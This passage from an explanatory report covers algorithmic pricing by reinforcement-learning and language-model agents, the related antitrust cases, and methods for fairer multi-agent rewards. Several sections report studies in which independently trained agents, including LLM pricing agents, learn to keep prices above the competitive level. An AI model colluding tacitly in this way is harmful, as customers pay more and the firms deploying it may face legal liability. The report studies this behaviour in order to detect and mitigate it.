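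Each agent's reward is still its own firm's profit. But to retaliate against a price cut, the agents have to remember past prices and value future profits. The railway agents see every company's fares, but their episodes end after five or seven days, which leaves little time for retaliation.

### The profit-gain index

To compare markets with different products and prices, economists use the profit-gain index:

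$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ is that average at the competitive outcome, and $\pi^M$ is that average when joint profit is at its maximum. At the competitive outcome, no firm could gain in a single round if it alone changed its price. The index is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the joint-profit maximum.

In game A, the competitive outcome (4, 1) gives an average of 2.5, and the joint maximum (6, 5) gives 5.5. If only firm 1 cuts its price, the firms earn (8, 0), with an average of 4, so

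$$\Delta = \frac{4 - 2.5}{5.5 - 2.5} = 0.5$$

Together, the firms have captured half of the possible extra profit, and all of that half went to one firm. The index does not measure how firms divide their profits, so it cannot replace the equality score.

### Q-learners that raise their prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first widely cited demonstration of tacit collusion by learning agents. Two firms sold similar products. An independent Q-learner set each firm's price and received that firm's profit as its reward. The agents chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. Each agent saw only the two firms' prices from the previous period, which gave it 225 states and a table of 3,375 values. The agents chose prices at random at first and explored less over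 time.

Calvano and colleagues did not instruct their agents to cooperate, and the agents could not communicate. Yet the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent for every combination of learning and exploration rates the researchers tried. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85 per cent over 1,000 sessions.

They then forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period. When both agents had settled on a price of 1.78, the other agent typically responded by lowering its own price by 13 per cent, to about 1.54. In most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time.

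Two further tests fit the theory of retaliation. When the agents' discount factor was only 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Agents with no memory of past prices also priced close to the competitive level. Adding competitors reduced the profit gain to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

Independent rewards did not reliably produce equal outcomes either. Although the two firms were identical, they settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions. In another 37 per cent, their prices were constant but different, and in the rest, prices moved in cycles.

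When costs differed, the less efficient firm benefited more. With unit costs of 1 and 0.5, the high-cost firm's profit relative to its rival's was about 27 per cent higher than under competition. Maximising joint profit would have favoured the low-cost firm, as in Schmalensee's model. In this case, training agents on their own profit made the firms' profits more equal, but customers paid more.

### Slow learning and identical agents

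At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the agents took 850,000 periods on average to settle. At one price change a day, that is more than 2,300 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices start to rise much earlier.

A firm could train its agent in a simulator instead, but the agent would then enter the market against a rival it had never met. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) tested this case by training 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, stopping all learning, and matching agents from different pairs. The average of a price-based index similar to the profit gain fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had earlier re-paired agents that kept learning, and the profit gain fell similarly, from 85 to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of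 periods.

Whether agents reach high prices also depends on whether their settings are identical. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, gave two Q-learners different exploration schedules. The agent that explored for longer could exploit the other once the other had settled, and it was hard for both to earn more than under competition. They also built a more flexible agent, which used a neural network and gave extra weight to recent experience. It adapted when its rival changed its pricing, and they conclude that such agents make high prices more likely again.

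The results depend heavily on the number of available prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 200 without training for longer, their index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes work in which enough exploration eliminated the effect, and reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

### Punishment or failed exploration?

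High prices can also mean that the agents have failed to discover a profitable price cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between genuine collusion, which rests on rewards and punishments, and spurious collusion, in which the algorithms never find such a cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) reviews literature reporting that algorithms that explore too little can reach high prices even if they have too little memory to make threats.

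Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found strong signs of failed exploration in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. They first confirmed the earlier result: a forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But when they forced one agent to *raise* its price, the other lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after a cut. In 914 pairs, the agents returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. The return to high prices after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the agents had punished the cut and then stopped.

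They also calculated the most profitable long-term plan against each frozen partner. On average, it would have earned 17.5 per cent more than the agent's actual behaviour. In five pairs trained with the original stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4 per cent. A single cut followed by a return to the old policy does not raise profit, but a longer plan that anticipates the partner's reactions often does, and the agents had stopped exploring before they found one.

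Calvano and colleagues also found evidence of real punishment. After a small forced price cut, both prices fell further, below the level of the cut, which would be odd if the pair were just returning to its usual prices. The rival also responded more harshly in settings with higher profit gains. Still, calculating the best long-term plan is the more demanding test of whether cutting could be profitable, and most pairs failed it.

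Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the explanation affects how long that price lasts. If the agents have overlooked a profitable price cut, a competitor with a better algorithm can find it and bring prices down. If retaliation makes every cut unprofitable, better algorithms will keep prices high.

### Evidence from other markets and algorithms

Many learning algorithms do compete. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB and in five of the seven with it. Two UCB agents playing each other, however, kept prices near the maximum.

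UCB (upper confidence bound) tries whichever action could plausibly turn out best, given how often it has tried each one. In *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024) simulated procurement auctions, where the lowest bid wins, and let each bidder choose between a fair and an inflated price. With two equal bidders, both UCB agents chose the inflated price 58 per cent of the time, compared with between 3 and 16 per cent for the four other methods. UCB makes no random choices, so identical agents tend to move in step, and Sadoune and colleagues think this is why they coordinate. With five unequal bidders, all five UCB agents chose the inflated price only 8 per cent of the time.

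Whether agents stay competitive also depends on what they control. Zai and Berry (2026), in *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, trained independent deep Q-networks to act for wireless providers. With two providers and no congestion, agents that set prices earned an average of 0.065 each. The competitive benchmark was 0 and the joint maximum 0.125, so the profit gain was 0.52. Agents that instead chose how many customers to serve ended close to the competitive outcome. When the pricing agents could not see past prices, they chose the lowest price available.

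Higher prices are not always worse for society. When Zai and Berry let providers share a congested band, tacit collusion slightly improved social welfare because prices stayed fairly low and there was less congestion. Zhao and Berman's sellers priced below the competitive level when searching was hard, but charged 1.70, against a competitive price of 1.47, when every shopper compared all the products. In Amazon data on more than 2,000 search terms, prices were likewise lower where high search costs coincided with heavy use of pricing algorithms. This correlation does not prove that the algorithms lowered prices.

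A single algorithm can go either way in the same market, as MADDPG did in the railway study when only the random seed changed.

### Language models as pricing agents

A firm can also let a language model set its prices and tell it to maximise the firm's profit. Slow learning is then much less of an obstacle. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that language models in a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues reached high prices within a few dozen periods.

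Lee put four sellers in a market like the one that Calvano and colleagues used. When all four ran the same model, the profit gain was 79 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 per cent for a DeepSeek model. GPT-5 nano achieved no gain because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, where sellers lose too many customers.

In markets that mixed the models, profits were unequal even though every seller had the same costs and the same instruction to maximise its own profit. Gemini did most to raise prices, opening with the highest and settling at the highest, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which followed it and priced slightly lower.

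Differences between sellers can also weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how far ahead each DeepSeek-R1 agent was told to plan, how much of its rivals' past prices it saw, and the number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
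| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Not every difference between agents helps customers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger version of the model with a smaller one, prices were still 21 per cent above the competitive level, because the larger version led and the smaller one followed.

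The information an agent receives may matter more than the model. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high if they saw the full record of recent prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every period. Agents that received summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history made the most difference.

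Apparently harmless differences in the wording of an agent's instructions can also substantially change the market outcome. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with two prompts. One stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor can increase sales. A firm that rewards its agent only for the firm's own profit can therefore still steer it towards or away from a price war through the wording of the prompt.

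### The missing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and Article 101 requires an agreement or a concerted practice. A railway that watches its rival's public fares and independently decides not to undercut them has not made an agreement or engaged in a concerted practice. The US Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behaviour alone does not prove a conspiracy. EU courts likewise let firms adapt intelligently to their competitors' conduct, as long as the firms do not coordinate through contact with each other.

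Calvano and colleagues warn that tacit collusion between algorithms would escape a policy aimed at explicit agreements. A ban on high prices would be hard to apply because a court would have to decide what each firm should have charged. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) recommends distinguishing prices above the competitive level, which algorithms can reach for many reasons, from collusion, the narrower case in which several firms' behaviour jointly sustains those prices.

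The law can still apply to firms that coordinate how they train their algorithms. Grondin and colleagues cite a brief by officials of the US Federal Trade Commission and argue that existing rules would cover competitors that agree on their algorithms' settings or use the same pretrained algorithm from a third party. In simulations, matching settings make high prices more likely. Firms that arranged to use matching settings would have made the agreement that is missing when each firm trains independently.

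### Shared pricing software

The main legal disputes concern software that several competitors use. RealPage sells American landlords a program that recommends rents. The US Department of Justice and several states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it used private data from landlords to recommend rents to their competitors. In November 2025 the department and RealPage filed a proposed settlement, which needed court approval. The settlement would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents and would let it train on their private data only if the data were at least a year old.

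These terms target the exchange of information but still let landlords use pricing software. Keppo and colleagues think their results support that approach, because prices were lower when one agent had less data about its rival.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued a software company and several Las Vegas Strip hotel operators that used its pricing recommendations. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in August 2025. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and argued only that each hotel's licence for the software restrained trade. The court disagreed because the hotels remained free to set their own prices. Buying the same program as a competitor is therefore not enough to violate section 1 of the Sherman Act.

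California went further with AB 325, in force since January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", which is one that two or more firms use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past its first stage. The law does not define competitors' data, so public fares might count. An agent that one railway builds and uses alone falls outside the definition.

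European enforcement has relied on the existing ban on concerted practices. *Eturas* (2016) concerned Lithuanian travel agencies that shared a booking system, whose operator had sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting. In 2018 the European Commission fined four electronics manufacturers for restricting online retailers' prices, and noted that retailers' price-matching software had spread the effect to other sellers.

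In all these cases, people had set the rules or supplied the data. None involved separate agents that had learned high prices by trial and error, so they do not close the legal gap.

Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, reports that defenders of pricing software say it makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower them in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also tempt cartel members to cheat when they expect high demand. A ban on all pricing algorithms would remove these benefits along with the harm.

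Two competing railways are legally safest if each builds its own agent, trains it on its own profit and uses only public information about its rival. They then avoid explicitly pooling their interests, which a court could treat as an agreement. But this doesn't guarantee low fares or equal profits, so the railways would have to monitor both after the agents start setting prices.

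## How can outcomes be made fairer when each agent keeps its own reward?

Designers can make outcomes fairer by including other firms' results or a penalty for inequality in each firm's reward. Firms can also pay each other, and public bodies can change what firms may charge or keep. Some of these remedies make firms more equal by weakening competition between them, which leaves passengers worse off.

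### Mixing the two rewards

The simplest change is the mixture from the ride-hailing study, a weighted average of the agent's own result $x_i$ and the team's mean $\bar{x}$:

$$r_i = (1-w)\,x_i + w\,\bar{x}$$

The reward is independent when $w$ is 0 and fully shared when $w$ is 1.

In game B, two agents at the rich site earn 5 each. If one moves to the poor site, it earns 2 and the other earns 10, so the mean rises to 6. The mover's weighted reward is then $2(1-w) + 6w = 2 + 4w$, which exceeds 5 only if $w$ is above 3/4. If the other agent is already at the poor site, an agent does better at the rich site for every $w$.

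The same calculation for game A, the price war, gives a less obvious result.

| Game | Weight $w$ | Outcome | Total | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 0.40 | (4, 1) | 5 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.40 to 0.57 | (8, 0) | 8 | 0.50 |
| A | Above 0.57 | (6, 5) | 11 | 0.95 |
| B | Below 0.75 | (5, 5) | 10 | 1.00 |
| B | Above 0.75 | (10, 2) or (2, 10) | 12 | 0.67 |

In game A, half-sharing ($w = 0.5$) is worse for the weaker firm than either fully independent or fully shared rewards. Firm 1's agent still gains by cutting its price (6 against 5.75). Firm 2's agent would receive 1.75 for matching the cut and 2 for keeping its price high. It therefore keeps its price high, which gives up its firm's last unit of profit but raises the total by 3. A designer who mixes rewards should test several weights, because an intermediate weight may not produce an intermediate outcome.

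Mixing rewards does not avoid the legal problem, because any weight above zero still requires competitors to share profit figures. In game A, a weight of 0.6 also stops undercutting as completely as full sharing does.

### Side payments

In game B, firms can reach the highest total and still earn equal amounts if the one at the rich site pays the other. With a payment of $t$, they earn $10 - t$ and $2 + t$. The firm at the poor site accepts only if it gets at least the 5 it could earn at the rich site, so $t$ must be at least 3. The firm at the rich site pays only if it keeps at least 5, so $t$ can be at most 5. A payment of 4 gives each firm 6.

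Each agent can still train on its own firm's income, as long as that income includes the payment. If the other firm is at the rich site, the agent earns 6 by going to the poor site and 5 by joining it. If the other firm is at the poor site, the agent earns 6 at the rich site and 1 at the poor one. The agents therefore split up, and each earns 6 regardless of which one gets the rich site.

Such payments between competitors raise the legal problem again. If the two sites are railway routes, one operator is paying its rival to leave a route. That divides the market, which courts normally treat as illegal per se, and passengers on the busier route lose their choice of operator. The equivalent in game A would be paying a rival not to undercut. A single owner of both operators could make the same transfer through internal accounting.

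An outside body can also make the payments. Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024), in *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, simulated three factories that buy parts from two suppliers. One supplier charges 2 per part but can make only 100 a day, while the other charges 5 and can make 450. If every factory orders from the cheap supplier, deliveries run late. A manager agent offers each factory a bonus $b_i$ that depends on how much it orders from each supplier, and learns to maximise

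$$\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i \left(r_i^t - b_i^t\right)$$

where $r_i^t$ is factory $i$'s reward before the bonus. Half of that reward came from the factory's own profit and half from whether at least 80 per cent of all orders left on time. Over ten runs, the manager raised the factories' average reward from 0.505 to 0.625. The bonuses made up less than 0.01 of that, so small payments changed behaviour a lot. Profits fell, but punctuality improved by more.

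Akatsuka and colleagues report averages over the three factories, so the gains may have been uneven. They also assume the factories learn naively and do not try to exploit the manager. A regulator would need a different objective, because a manager that maximised the railways' total profit would learn to pay them not to undercut each other.

### Penalties for inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of human preferences from economics. Each agent keeps its own reward but loses some of it when results differ:

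$$u_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

The $\alpha$ term works like envy, since it penalises an agent for earning less than others, and the $\beta$ term works like guilt. Because agents earn rewards at different moments, they compare running totals in which each reward counts for less over time.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in the apple-collecting games Clean Up and Harvest. Guilt worked well in Clean Up, where two of the five agents learned to clean the river consistently and the group collected many apples. Envy helped only in Harvest, where a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining agents that picked too many. Each fine took 50 points from its target and 1 from the agent that imposed it, so the group lost much of the reward it had saved. Guilty agents were also easy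 to exploit, and cooperation in Clean Up depended on the whole group having guilt.

In game B, these penalties keep both agents at the rich site, with equal results and a total of 10. In game A, the guilt penalty can keep prices high. If firm 2 undercuts firm 1, it earns 7 instead of 5 but ends up 6 ahead, so the penalty outweighs the gain when $\beta$ is above 1/3. For firm 1, the threshold is slightly lower, at 2/7. The price war also remains stable, so the firms could settle on either outcome. The formula compares the firms only with each other and leaves out customers, who would gain from a price cut.

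Agents need to know each other's rewards to compare them. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) partly removes this requirement by having each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. In Clean Up with five agents, those that added the others' true average reward to their own collected the most apples, 1,530 in total, but two agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that relied on estimates collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

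These agents still needed each other's observations and actions during training, which for railways would include private ticket sales. When each agent could see only the area around it, the inequity-averse version failed because agents misjudged how well the others would do. Railway operators also see only part of their market, so the method may not work for them even though it succeeded when agents had a full view.

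### Welfare functions

Designers can also replace the sum of results with a welfare function that favours the worst-off, such as the generalised Gini function used earlier for game B. For $D$ results sorted from lowest to highest, it is

$$G_w(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k\, u_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_D$$

*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains agents on such functions with a method called SOTO. Each agent has two networks. The first is trained to improve the agent's own result, and its recommended actions are passed to the second, which is trained to improve the welfare function. The results $u$ can belong to users instead of agents, so a railway could in principle include the results of students and business travellers in the formula. However, the method assumes that each user's result depends on only one agent, which isn't true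 for a passenger who chooses between two operators or needs both for a connection.

The result also depends on whether the welfare function is applied before or after averaging over rounds. Suppose the agents in game B toss a coin before each round to decide who gets the rich site. The worse-off agent earns 2 in every round, but over many rounds both average 6. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for applying the welfare function to expected returns, which here gives a minimum of 6. Applying it to each round and then averaging gives 2, which would rank (5, 5) above the coin toss. For companies that add up their profits over a year, the average over many rounds is more relevant.

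Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, combine a welfare function with partial sharing. Agent $i$ maximises

$$J_i = \log V_i + a \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j$$

where $V_j$ is agent $j$'s expected return and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of altruism. Logarithms make proportional changes count equally, so a gain of 1 matters five times as much to an agent that earns 2 as to one that earns 10.

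They also derive the altruism needed to make cooperation stable in a two-player dilemma. If each player earns $R$ when both cooperate, and a lone defector earns $T$ while the other player earns $S$, then $a$ has to be at least

$$\frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

For example, suppose two firms earn 6 each at high prices, and a firm that cuts its price alone earns 8 and leaves its rival with 3. The threshold weight on the rival's profit is about 0.42 with the logarithmic objective and two thirds without logarithms. The logarithmic objective needs less altruism because it gives heavy weight to the rival's loss of half its profit.

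In Clean Up, seven agents trained with full altruism under this objective collected about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 when they maximised the plain sum. With the plain sum, only two agents learned to harvest, and the equality score was near 0.2. The total was highest at $a = 0.7$, and every version of the fair objective trained with the same PPO-based algorithm scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for equality.

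Agents that optimise the plain sum perfectly get the highest possible total reward. The gap between 120 and 40 therefore shows that the fair objective was easier to learn from in this experiment. Xu and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with a stronger algorithm for the plain sum. They also had no proof that their training converges.

Their follow-up, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), supplies one, under assumptions that include exact calculations and a finite number of states. All agents maximise $\sum_i U_\alpha(\nu + V_i)$, where $\nu$ is a small constant that keeps the expression positive and

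$$U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad U_1(x) = \log x$$

Here $\alpha$ measures aversion to inequality, not altruism. A value of 0 gives the plain sum, and at very high values only the worst-off agent counts. If we ignore $\nu$, the equal outcome of game B scores higher than (10, 2) once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.65. The proof shows that no update lowers the objective and that training approaches a point where no agent acting alone can raise it, though this point may not be the best joint plan.

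An objective that all agents maximise together is a shared reward, whatever its formula. To use one, competing firms would need the same agreement and data as for the plain sum of their rewards, and a fairer division between them would not excuse that agreement.

### Fair allocation by a central controller

A designer can also measure fairness separately and add it to the total. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, did this for problems in which a central controller hands out scarce resources. Each agent estimates the value of every option open to it, and the controller picks the feasible allocation with the highest total value. The objective is

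$$(1-\beta)\,U + \beta F$$

where $U$ is the agents' total result and $F$ is minus the variance of their accumulated results. To learn its part of the fairness term, an agent needs only its own accumulated result and the average.

In one test, four agents competed for a job that only one could hold at a time. FEN, an earlier fairness method, reached a total of 99.9, but the worst-off agent got nothing. A version of *DECAF* that learns separate estimates for $U$ and $F$ reached 95.8, and its worst-off agent got 22.2, close to the 24 each would get from an equal split. Separate estimates also let the owner change $\beta$ after training. But earlier methods did about as well as *DECAF* in a test where the controller valued some agents more than others. The earlier methods were also not designed for a central controller, so Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them.

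The weight $\beta$ is hard to interpret because variance depends on the unit of measurement. In game B, (5, 5) scores higher than (10, 2) when $\beta$ exceeds 1/9. If we recorded the amounts in cents instead of euros, the threshold would be about 1/800. Kumar and Yeoh chose weights from 0.2 to 1 in their five tests, so a weight that works in one market is a poor guide to another. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) avoids hand-tuned penalties by making fairness a constraint, though someone still has to decide how much inequality to allow.

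A public body that allocates track capacity could use such a controller without asking the operators to pool profits or coordinate fares. It would still have to keep each operator's estimates secret from the others, because the estimates reveal how much a train slot is worth to that operator. With only two operators, each could work out the other's profit even from the average result.

### Fairness to the people served

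La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, compare groups instead of individuals. Their method, Fair-PPO, subtracts a penalty from the PPO objective:

$$L^{\text{fair}} = a\,\left|\bar{G}_1 - \bar{G}_0\right| + b\,\left|\bar{V}_1 - \bar{V}_0\right|$$

$\bar{G}_1$ and $\bar{G}_0$ are the two groups' average rewards in the last episode, and $\bar{V}_1$ and $\bar{V}_0$ are the averages the critic predicts for the future. The penalty therefore covers both past and expected differences.

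One test simulated a hospital with 300 patients a day. Three agents assigned escorts, sent patients to wards and moved doctors between wards. The penalty compared patients with and without a physical impairment, so it measured fairness between patients, not between agents.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO ($a = 0.25$, $b = 0.5$) | 105.8 | 6.62 |
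| Fair-PPO ($a = 0.5$, $b = 0.25$) | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

One version of Fair-PPO narrowed the gap by 3 per cent while treating almost as many patients. The other narrowed it by 22 per cent but treated 35 per cent fewer patients. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as PPO, but its gap was a third larger. An impaired patient might well prefer SOTO's hospital, so a small gap alone does not show that a system treats the disadvantaged group well.

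This approach suits competing firms better than the other approaches do. A railway could train its agent on its own profit, minus a penalty for the difference in outcomes between students and business travellers. It would need to know which group each passenger belongs to, but it would not need information from its rivals or an agreement with them. A regulator could require such a penalty or limit the difference.

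### A language model as the judge

Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025), in *FairMarket-RL*, let a language model judge fairness. After each round of trading, the model reads a summary of prices, sales and profits and returns two scores between 0 and 1, one for fairness to buyers ($F_B$) and one for fairness between sellers ($F_S$). In simplified form, seller $i$'s reward is

$$R_i = \pi_i + \lambda_B\, F_B + \lambda_S\, F_S\, m_i$$

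where $\pi_i$ is its profit minus penalties for unmet demand and unsold stock, and $m_i$ is its share of all sales. The weights $\lambda_B$ and $\lambda_S$ start at zero and rise during training, so agents learn to trade before fairness counts.

With two sellers and one buyer, the agents met the buyer's full demand in 92.1 per cent of rounds, and the fairness scores averaged 0.88 and 0.87. When Jadhav and colleagues switched the judge off, the scores fell to between 0.35 and 0.40, the agents met only about 70 per cent of demand, and one seller earned about 35 per cent more than the other. The higher scores with the judge on are weak evidence, because the agents trained to satisfy the judge that scored them. The differences in profit and in the share of demand met are more convincing. The formula also, oddly, gives a larger bonus for fairness between sellers to the seller that sells more.

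The same team applied the method to households that trade solar power in *Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025). In a 90-day simulation with ten producing households and three that only consumed, the consumers' bills were 27 to 28 per cent lower than if they had bought everything from the grid. Jain's index was above 0.90 in about two thirds of hours and never fell below 0.70. The comparison with the grid does not show how much the judge contributed, because households might also save money by trading without it.

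In the electricity market, one of the judge's scores is higher when prices are closer together. Sellers who all charge the monopoly price would get a perfect score. Any fairness score for a market of competing firms should therefore also account for how high prices are.

The methods differ in who could realistically use them.

| Method | Who could apply it | Data it needs | Whose outcomes it compares |
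|---|---|---|---|
| Reward mixing | One owner | All agents' results | None directly |
| Inequity aversion | One owner | All agents' results, or estimates from their behaviour | Agents |
| Welfare functions | One owner or a public operator | Results or expected returns of everyone in the formula | Agents or users |
| *DECAF* | A platform or public body that allocates capacity | Agents' estimates and the average result | Agents |
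| Fair-PPO | A single firm, or a regulator that requires it | Outcomes by group | Groups of agents or customers |
| *FairMarket-RL* | A trading platform | A record of every trade | Buyers and sellers |

### Measures that leave training alone

Public bodies can also change the firms' incomes or the fares and let each firm train its agent as it likes. The agents then learn under the new rules, so the effect of each measure depends on how it changes their incentives.

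**Fixed transfers** add or subtract the same amount whatever an agent does, so they do not change the ranking of its actions. In game A, competition leaves firm 1 with 4 and firm 2 with 1. If the state takes 1.5 from firm 1 each day and gives it to firm 2, both end up with 2.5 and customers keep the low price, which they would lose under a shared reward.

**Taxes on profit** behave differently if the state returns the money to the firms. With a tax rate of $\tau$ and an equal division of the proceeds, firm $i$ keeps

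$$(1-\tau)\,x_i + \tau\,\bar{x}$$

which is the formula for reward mixing, with the tax rate as the weight. In game A, a rate above 57 per cent would make undercutting unprofitable for agents that train on income after tax and transfers. The firms would have made no agreement, but customers would pay the same high price as under a shared reward. A tax whose proceeds go elsewhere avoids this problem, since keeping a constant fraction of its profit does not change what a firm finds most profitable.

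**Access charges** can steer firms towards different routes. Suppose an infrastructure manager in game B charges 4 for using the rich site and, if exactly one agent is at each site, gives the money to the agent at the poor site. The agents split up and earn (6, 6), as they would with a side payment, but without the firms agreeing to stay out of each other's markets. The manager has to know roughly what each site is worth, and should also check what passengers lose when only one operator serves the better route.

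**Price caps and discounted fares** protect passengers directly. For example, suppose a train has ten seats and ten potential passengers: four business travellers who would pay up to 10 each and six students who would pay up to 3 each. The operator pays nothing to run the train and charges everyone the same fare unless a rule requires a discount.

| Rule | Full fare | Student fare | Revenue | Passengers |
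|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Price cap of 3 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| 30% student discount | 10 | 7 | 40 | 4 |
| 70% student discount | 10 | 3 | 58 | 10 |

Without a rule, the operator earns the most by excluding every student, as the single agent did in the railway study. The 30 per cent discount changes nothing, because the operator would lose money by lowering its full fare far enough for students to travel. The 70 per cent discount fills the train and raises revenue. With only four seats, however, every student who travelled would take the place of someone willing to pay more. The price cap helps both groups but costs the operator a quarter of its revenue, which could matter if running the train were expensive.

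Neither caps nor discounts make the operators' profits equal. In game A, a cap that ruled out the high price would hold the firms at (4, 1). A government that wanted both affordable fares and more equal profits could combine the cap with a fixed transfer.

### A decision procedure

1. **Establish who owns the agents.** A single owner can use a shared reward, a welfare function or internal payments, since it does not need an agreement with anyone else. It may still overcharge its customers, so it should go straight to step 3.

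2. **If there are several owners, check whether they compete or could start to.** Firms that do not compete can consider a shared reward. Competitors should train separately on their own profits and leave any equalising to a public body. Firms that both compete and connect, like operators 2 and 3 in the railway study, could confine sharing to the revenue from through tickets, if the law allows it.

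3. **Decide who should be treated fairly, and by what measure.** For equality between competing firms, fixed transfers do the least damage to competition. For fairness between passenger groups, a firm can add a penalty to its own agent's reward, and a regulator can set discounts or caps. If both matter, the designer needs a separate measure for each, because a single combined score could hide a loss to passengers behind a gain in equality between firms.

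4. **Test the trained agents before they set real prices.** The tests should cover:
   - each firm's profit, before and after any transfers, and the total;
   - fares and the share of people travelling, separately for each passenger group;
   - the same figures under today's fares and under agents trained only on their own profit;
   - several training runs with different random seeds, including the worst run;
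   - rivals that the agents did not meet in training;
   - whether one firm could profit by cutting its fares while the others' policies stay fixed.

Averages can hide rare but serious cases, such as a holiday when one group cannot afford any train. *FairTest* (2026) applies search-based testing, in which the tester actively looks for failures, to fairness in multi-agent systems. If the agents keep learning after launch, the firms or the regulator should repeat the tests regularly, because the policies that passed will no longer be the ones setting fares.
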